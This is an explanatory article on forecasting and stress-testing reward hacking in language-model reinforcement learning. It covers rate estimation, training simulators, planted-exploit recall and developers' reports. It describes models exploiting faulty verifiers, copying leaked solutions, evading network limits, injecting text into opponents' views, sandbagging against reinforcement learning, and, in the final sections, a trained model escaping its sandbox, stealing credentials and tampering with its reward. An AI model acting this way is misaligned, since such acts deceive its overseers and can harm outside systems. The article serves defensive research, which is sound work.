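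Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the method on tiny language models with one to four layers. The rare event was the model predicting a particular next token on a random input, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling, with gradients guiding the choice of inputs, was the most accurate method they tried.

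Importance sampling has to find at least one example of the event, so it is at least as hard as searching for an exploit. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need an example. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the rare output. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. In principle it could estimate the rate of a hack that nobody has seen, but they tested it only on single-token outputs, whereas a coding hack is a whole program.

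### Borrowing the start of the reasoning

EleutherAI applied importance sampling to coding hacks with a method it calls reasoning interpolation, which supplied the openings from a fine-tuned copy described earlier. The method works as follows:

1. Copy the model under study and fine-tune the copy on coding questions followed directly by cheating solutions, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
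2. Let the donor reason before it answers. In EleutherAI's experiment it still cheated successfully about 34% of the time, usually after reasoning that stated an intention to exploit the verifier.
3. Take the first few words of reasoning from the donor's successful hacks, place them at the start of the original model's reasoning and let that model continue.
4. Run the finished program through the faulty and secure verifiers to check whether it is a hack.
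5. Multiply each hack by the opening's probability under the original model and divide by its probability under the donor. Average the results over attempts and problems.

The donor never trains on reasoning text, so the openings of its reasoning should be probable under both the donor and the original model.

EleutherAI tested the estimates on GPT-OSS-20B as fine-tuning made the model increasingly likely to hack. At the early checkpoints, EleutherAI measured the true hacking rate by sampling 64 answers per problem without supplying the opening of the answer.

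| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Estimate / measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 0.0017 |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 0.003 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.18 |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 110% | 44% | 2.5 |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.7 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, which makes a risky run look safe. At the first checkpoint's estimated rate, a run of 76,800 samples would be expected to contain 0.0002 hacks, compared with 22 at the measured rate. The estimates became roughly right only once hacks were common enough to find by plain sampling. The last three estimates still exceed 100%, which is impossible for a rate but can happen when a few samples have very large weights.

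The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to each exploit type's estimates over the first two or three checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit would emerge, meaning that the model would eventually use it in more than 10% of its answers. The score below is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen exploit type that emerged above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

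| Source of the openings | Two checkpoints | Three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Donor copied from the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Claude, prompted to write them | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The perfect score came from an easy test. It had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten exploit types that didn't emerge came from control models trained on other data. The test therefore mostly measured whether the slopes could distinguish a model that was learning to cheat from models that weren't, but a developer needs to know which exploits will emerge within a single run.

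EleutherAI's biggest caveat is that it used supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on cheating solutions raises the hacking rate smoothly and predictably, whereas EleutherAI had earlier struggled to get models to hack at all through reinforcement learning.

The early hacks also looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 hacks followed reasoning with no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, only a sixth did. Most of the donor's openings led toward deliberate cheating, so they missed the path that early hacks usually took.

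### Simulating the whole run

A developer can't predict when hacking will take over from the starting rate alone, even if it is accurate, because the timing also depends on the training recipe. Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that tracks how often a policy hacks on each prompt instead of modeling its weights. Their main environment has 992 programming problems with a loophole that lets the policy replace the function that tests its code.

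For each prompt, SimHack stores three shares that add up to 1: correct answers, hacks and everything else. It begins with shares measured by sampling the policy before training. One simulated step goes as follows:

1. Pick the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. For each one, draw as many answers as the recipe calls for at random, according to the prompt's current shares.
3. Weight each correct answer or hack by how far its reward is above or below the average for its prompt, as GRPO does.
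4. Update the shares of every prompt, including those not in the batch.

The update rule is

new shares ∝ α × old shares + β

where α and β both depend on the answers just drawn. α strengthens or weakens habits that the policy already has, and β adds new tendencies. Both can spread a behavior between prompts, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. In practice, SimHack applies the update to log-odds, which keeps every share between 0 and 1. For example, if a prompt starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% other answers, raising the log-odds of hacking over other answers by 2 increases the share of hacks to about 7%.

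SimHack estimates α and β by finding the values that make the shares recorded in real runs most likely. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, all with the same recipe, and then predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter policy under eight recipes. The recipes differed in learning rate, prompt order and number of samples per prompt. For each recipe, they compared 100 simulated runs with real runs that had not been used to fit the simulator.

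The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Real runs of the same recipe vary so much that a few of them predict others poorly, while the simulator can average over 100 runs.

Of the eight recipes, the one with the lowest learning rate had an error of exactly zero for both methods. Runs that never reach onset count as reaching it at the last step, so hacking probably never took over in that recipe's real or simulated runs. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

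The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger policy, so the simulator saves compute if a developer wants to compare three or more recipes. That comparison leaves out the compute used to measure the starting shares, for which Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 problems. This came to about a million answers, roughly 20 times the number sampled in an average run of the larger policy.

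The simulator also needs earlier runs on the same prompts and a detector that recognizes the hacks. If a prompt produces no hacks in the initial samples, SimHack assigns it a small positive share, so its forecast for very rare exploits depends partly on an assumed number.

### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

Policies with higher starting rates don't always reach onset sooner, so exposure is more useful for predicting which exploit will come first under one recipe than for predicting when hacking will start under another. Deng and colleagues found that changing the recipe moved the onset even with the same starting policy.

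Prompt order had a large effect on the onset of hacking. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four hand-designed orders and tested them in real training. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the policy solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. Starting with the easiest problems led to earlier onset than many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems are left for later, when few honest answers succeed and compete with hacks.

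*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* found the opposite effect when it mixed easier problems into the training set. Hacking developed more slowly and was less frequent. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how many honest answers earn reward when the policy starts to sample hacks. Mixing in easy problems keeps that number up throughout the run, while putting them first uses them up early. CATCH, a 2026 testbed for coding exploits that Lyu and colleagues discuss, also found that both a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward affect when hacking emerges.

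In the same study of monitors, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack the tests in only 0.09% of its answers before training, or about once every four steps at 256 answers per step. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked 79% of the test problems. In Lyu's runs, onset time was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and extrapolating to a rate of 0.09% would put onset after step 1,000. The learning rate in the Qwen3-4B experiments was 70 times as high as Lyu's, which probably explains much of the difference.

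### Cheats in the fine-tuning data

In *Countdown-Code*, contaminated data made hacking possible in models that had resisted it, and the amount of contamination also affected when hacking began. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. In all three models, hacking began latest with the 5% set. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of cheats affected only the timing, since hacking reached about 80% in every case. In Qwen2.5-3B, hacking leveled off at about 19% with the 5% set and around 50% with the other two.

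The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. The original set of 15,600 solutions contained about 190 cheats, and Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on it. The smaller set contained only 100 cheats, but they made up 5% of it, and training on it led to four times as much hacking.

The data also influenced which exploit the policy used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen cheats during fine-tuning, almost always changed the test script. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle's target. Removing every cheat from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B kept hacking near zero for the whole run, and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy tested. This remedy requires a reliable check on every solution, but only once, before training.

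### Is any exploit too rare to matter?

Prime Intellect argues that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. Its report gives the starting rates of six words, each of which earned a hidden bonus in a separate 100-step run with the ancient-forest prompt.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
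| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Doubling the starting rate saved only a few steps when the rate was above 1%. At lower rates, most of the time passed before the policy had enough examples to learn from.

The lowest rates are uncertain. All six are multiples of one in 640, so they probably come from 640 sampled stories, of which one contained "Tuesday", two "copper" and three "ocean". One hit in 640 is consistent with any true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The experiment also can't show what happens to far rarer exploits. A policy that would write an exploit once in a billion answers will almost certainly never sample it in a run of 76,800 answers, so whether an exploit is rare enough for training to miss depends on the length of the run.

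Prime Intellect also found that attempts to prevent hacking could speed it up. In its experiments with the bonus word "silver", telling the model not to write about metals moved the takeoff from step 64 to step 41 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from step 66 to step 53 in a 3-billion-parameter one, possibly because mentioning metals made related words more likely. Adding a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, also encouraged hacking, because it made it harder to improve at the visible task. The report doesn't show how much these numbers vary between repeated runs, so the smaller gaps could be chance.

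### Previewing a reward without training

All of these methods look for hacks that someone can already detect. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) instead uses policies already trained on other rewards to predict the policy that a new reward would produce. The developer can then read the predicted policy's answers before starting a run. The method predicts the result of training, but not how long training would take to reach it.

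PoEM needs several policies that started from the same reference model. For each policy, it calculates an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing the answer and the reference model's. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's log-ratio is proportional to the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. If a new reward equals twice reward A plus reward B, its best policy therefore has a log-ratio equal to twice that of A's best policy plus that of B's, again apart from a constant for each prompt.

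The method scores a small set of sample answers with the new reward, then uses linear regression to fit weights that predict those scores from the old policies' log-ratios. It uses these weights to combine the models' probabilities and generates new text one token at a time. For example, if a token has a probability of 10% under the reference model, 20% under policy A and 5% under policy B, weights of 2 and 1 give it a combined value of 10% × 2² × ½ = 20%, before rescaling so that all tokens' probabilities add up to 100%.

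When the new reward combined the old ones, the predictions were close to the results of real training. On math problems with a reward for both correctness and length, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and the predicted average length was within 15 tokens. PoEM can also work for rewards that are not combinations of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family. The predicted policy earned the same reward as the trained one and was closer to it than the policy from a second training run was.

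A low coverage score is a sign that a preview may be unreliable. The score measures how well the old policies' log-ratios explain variation in the new reward on answers left out of the regression. In a test that held out each of 50 rewards in turn, 3 of the 23 predictions with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. A prediction failed if it recovered less than half the gain from training and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was.

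For stress-testing, the main weakness is that coverage depends on the sample answers. If an exploit appears in none of them, it affects neither the weights nor the coverage score, so a preview can miss it and still look trustworthy. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this and have not tested whether PoEM predicts rare failures. Their theory also assumes a KL penalty, which many of the training runs that ended in hacking did not use. A preview is more likely to reveal a flaw that affects many answers, such as a reward that favors length.

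## Testing rewards for the most capable models

Developers can use a much larger model to stress-test a small policy's reward before training, but they have no larger model to use when the policy is the strongest model available. Exact planners are still powerful in small environments, as are token searches on very short answers, but neither can handle a long task on a computer. The best attacker for such a task is another agent, which at best matches the policy at the start of training, before the policy improves.

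An optimizer's strength depends on several things, however, and a developer can supply some of them separately. Zhong and colleagues built their hacker-fixer loop on this idea. A weak model that could read the verifier's code produced repairs that held up well against much stronger models without that access.

### Substitutes for a stronger attacker

A weak model found the KernelBench trick that 49 attempts without the grader's code had missed, because it could read that code instead of guessing. Reading the grader helps much less when the flaw lies elsewhere in the environment. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training an agent on a mix of tasks, some of which left the reference solution on the machine, in version history, build folders or package caches. In one early run, the policy used leaked solutions in 12.33% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that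 earned a reward. The developers then removed the leaks. An attacker who studied only the tests could easily have overlooked them, because a copied solution is working code and the tests should accept it.

Extra attempts find exploits that the attacker can reach but rarely tries, though some exploits are so rare that finding them takes a very large number of attempts. *Reward Hacking* is an outside summary of the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. According to the summary, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, which let it download data that shortened the task. At that success rate, a developer would need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

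Telling a model to cheat makes exploits more common, often by a lot. It mostly brings out exploits that a model reaches by planning to cheat, and it can miss those that a policy finds by accident, such as an unfinished solution that happens to pass. Models also don't always follow the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, still wrote many honest solutions in Zhong's audit. An attacking model may even hold back on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform deliberately and found that they could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their hidden abilities.

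Fine-tuning on known exploits gives an attacker practice with techniques it would otherwise rarely try. This only partly helps it find new exploits, since models fine-tuned on half of the djinn exploit types found about a third of the other half when told to look. The developer also has to contain the resulting model, because a habit of cheating can spread to other behavior.

People can supply ideas that models lack. Zhong and colleagues' repairs to Terminal-Bench worked less well against attacks devised by people than against attacks devised by a model. The researchers say that some human-found exploits require creative leaps that agents currently miss. Giving a capable model such an idea takes little effort, because the model adapts it to each task. But a list of published exploits includes only those already found.

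### Do models of the same generation share ideas?

Zhong and colleagues argue that the lack of a stronger attacker matters less than it seems, because a developer can test a reward with the same class of model that will train on it. They reason that what a policy samples in training depends on what it learned beforehand. An attacker of the same generation has learned from similar data and has similar abilities, so it is unlikely to miss an exploit that the policy would find. An exploit that neither would try does no harm in training.

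Their KernelBench results support part of this argument. The table shows how often two stronger models, attacking without hints or code, got past repairs based on Gemini 3 Flash's attacks. Each rate comes from about 49 attempts at a single task.

| Repairs based on Gemini 3 Flash's attacks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 76% | 61% |
| Flash without the code | 20% | 61% |
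| Flash without the code, plus defenses from other tasks | 0% | 6% |
| Flash with the code | 0% | 0% |

When Flash was the only attacker and could not see the code, repairs based on its attacks cut the stronger Gemini model's success rate by almost three quarters but did nothing against Claude. The two Gemini models evidently tried similar tricks, while Claude probably relied on one that Flash never used. A developer training a Claude model would have learned little from these attacks. When Flash could see the code, it found enough for the repairs to stop both the stronger Gemini model and Claude.

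Attackers from other model families are most useful alongside one from the policy's own family. The attacker from the same family shows what the policy is likely to try, and the others expose flaws that this attacker misses. Outside attackers help less when a developer's model is far ahead of its rivals, because they are all much weaker than the policy.

Even if the attacker had all the same ideas as the policy, a stress test would cover less than training, because a training run makes far more attempts. The attacker may also share the policy's errors. If it wrongly treats a method as correct, it won't report the method as a cheat, and a judge built from the same model may label the result honest. The true reward should therefore come from a person, a program or a different model family, even when the attacker is closely related to the policy.

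### When training goes beyond the starting ideas

The argument from shared ideas assumes that training mostly amplifies what the policy could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this assumption. It found that the reasoning abilities of models trained with verifiable rewards stayed within those of their base models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered wrongly before a short training run and correctly after it. The original model solved each of these problems at least once in 64 attempts.

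A training run of standard length may not expose every flaw in a grader. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one grader was biased toward a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, and another toward rigid formats in medical answers. The policies didn't learn to exploit either bias in a standard-length run. The researchers think this is because answers with these features are uncommon in those tasks, and that the policies would probably discover the biases in a much longer run.

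Two controlled experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model new strategies. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters. The model first learned to apply one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder puzzles one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the puzzles on the two hardest of five levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, 16 attempts were often enough. The model had learned to combine several replacements into one valid step, a method absent from its earlier training. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

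This reward could be exploited because it checked only the format and the final letter. A false step that led to the right letter would have received full reward. Reinforcement learning still kept false steps rare. GRPO discourages anything that is more common in failed answers than in successful answers to the same prompt, and false steps apparently led to failure more often than success. It would not discourage an exploit that usually works.

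In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a more sudden change with programming puzzles in an invented language. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't work because no program ever passed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to pass-or-fail after this warm-up. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the pass rate climbed to nearly 100%. The model wrote 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 over those 450 steps.

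Both experiments measured honest skill, but a policy could plausibly combine familiar pieces into an exploit in the same way. A thousand attempts by an exact copy of the starting policy might not reveal that exploit. Partial credit needs extra care because it can lead a policy toward an exploit that a pass-or-fail reward would never have started to reinforce.

Repeating the stress test with each new checkpoint partly closes this gap, because the attacker gains whatever abilities training has added. How it responds to grading may also have changed. OpenAI reports that in o3 and newer models, reasoning about the setup of a scenario, as opposed to the task itself, increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. But periodic tests miss what happens between checkpoints. In a run like Sun's, a developer who tested every 500 steps could find nothing at one checkpoint and a fully established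 habit at the next.

### Measuring an attacker with planted exploits

If an attacker finds nothing, the reward may be sound or the attacker may be weak. To tell these apart, a developer can plant exploits in the environment and run the attacker without revealing where they are. The share it finds is its recall:

recall = planted exploits found / exploits planted

estimated number of real exploits = real exploits found / recall

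Suppose a developer plants 40 exploits and the attacker finds 28, for a recall of 70%. If the attacker also finds 14 exploits that nobody planted, the developer can estimate that there are 14 / 0.7 = 20 unplanted exploits in total, so about six remain unfound. With only 40 planted exploits, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, which would leave between about 3 and 12 unfound.

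If the attacker finds no real exploits, the estimate is zero whatever the recall, but recall still affects how likely the attacker was to miss any that exist. An attacker with a recall of 70% would miss a single real exploit 30% of the time, but if there were five independent exploits, it would miss all five only about 0.2% of the time.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* shows how to count planted exploits automatically. The researchers wrapped text games in a simulated file system and added four kinds of exploit. A player could open a file containing the solution, use a bug in the visible source code, read the opponent's private instructions, or insert text into what the opponent sees. Since the researchers know what they planted, a program can flag each use without a judge interpreting the transcript. For five of their 12 models, the table shows the share of three-game runs in which the model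 used each kind of exploit.

| Model | Solution file | Source-code bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Inserting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

Nobody told these models to cheat, so the figures reflect willingness as well as ability, and an instructed attacker would probably score higher. The figures still show how much recall depends on which kinds of bug the developer plants. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the attacker, these rates are its recall, and it finds nine real exploits. A developer who planted only source-code bugs would estimate 9 / 0.36 = 25 real exploits. One who planted all four kinds and used the average rate of 9.5% would estimate about 95.

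Planted exploits can also show which substitute for a stronger optimizer is worth using. If runs are independent, three runs of Grok 4.1 Fast would open the solution file at least once 92% of the time, compared with 56% for one run. But it never inserted text into the opponent's view, and more runs would do little to change that. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro would insert text there 31% of the time.

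Recall measured on planted exploits is reliable only if real exploits are about as hard to find, and they are probably harder. Nobody can plant an exploit that nobody has thought of, so measured recall is likely to be too high. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also warns that its approach assumes a clean environment and is poorly suited to complex ones with existing bugs. A developer with such an environment would have to plant exploits in a cleaned-up copy, where the attacker may behave differently.

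The same technique can check whether a training run is long enough for the policy to find flaws. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the box normally used to mark a final result. The policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, which showed that their 300-step runs were long enough for it to find an easy flaw. EleutherAI has suggested studying "canaries", easily hackable problems in an evaluation set, as a warning that hacking has begun.

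### What developers report

Anthropic described the problem in unusual detail in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31 after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company began building tools to monitor training after Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it had noticed only late in training. Those tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

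By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could review them, and a person had to decide on each flagged one. Hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. A stronger attacker would have added to the backlog, because each exploit it found would also have needed a person's decision and a fix.

In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after a fix and a new review. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Other flaws went undetected.

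Some problems became visible only during the main run. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing code comments to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

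Anthropic's system card for that model covers reward hacking and the review of training data. According to the outside summary, the company examined several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarize them in stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, also covers reward hacking and lying in training environments. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is one of the best models the company has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, reviews that depend on reading transcripts become less reliable as models improve.

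In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments known to be hackable, to find out what happens when flawed environments stay in training. Monitors had caught earlier models cheating in some of them, and quality reviews had found the flaws in others. The model learned to hack these environments and began cheating in other settings too. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The checkpoint the researchers started from never carried out an unauthorized attack.

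The trained model behaved well when there was no clear grader, so ordinary behavioral tests gave little sign of the problem. The experiment measures the harm of leaving known flaws in place and can't cover environments whose flaws nobody has detected. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter. They call for developers to attack their own environments, monitor training transcripts and limit the damage from hacks they fail to prevent.

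Anthropic already uses the model under test to attack its evaluation sandboxes, and it asks outside testers to do the same. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision and without internet access. This attacker can see the code, has been told to attack it, and can come up with the same exploits as the model under test. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents often look for workarounds when they can't complete a task.

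In a later assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test similar to a planted exploit. The test is a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured to have no solution within the permitted scope, so any model that solves it must have gone outside that scope.
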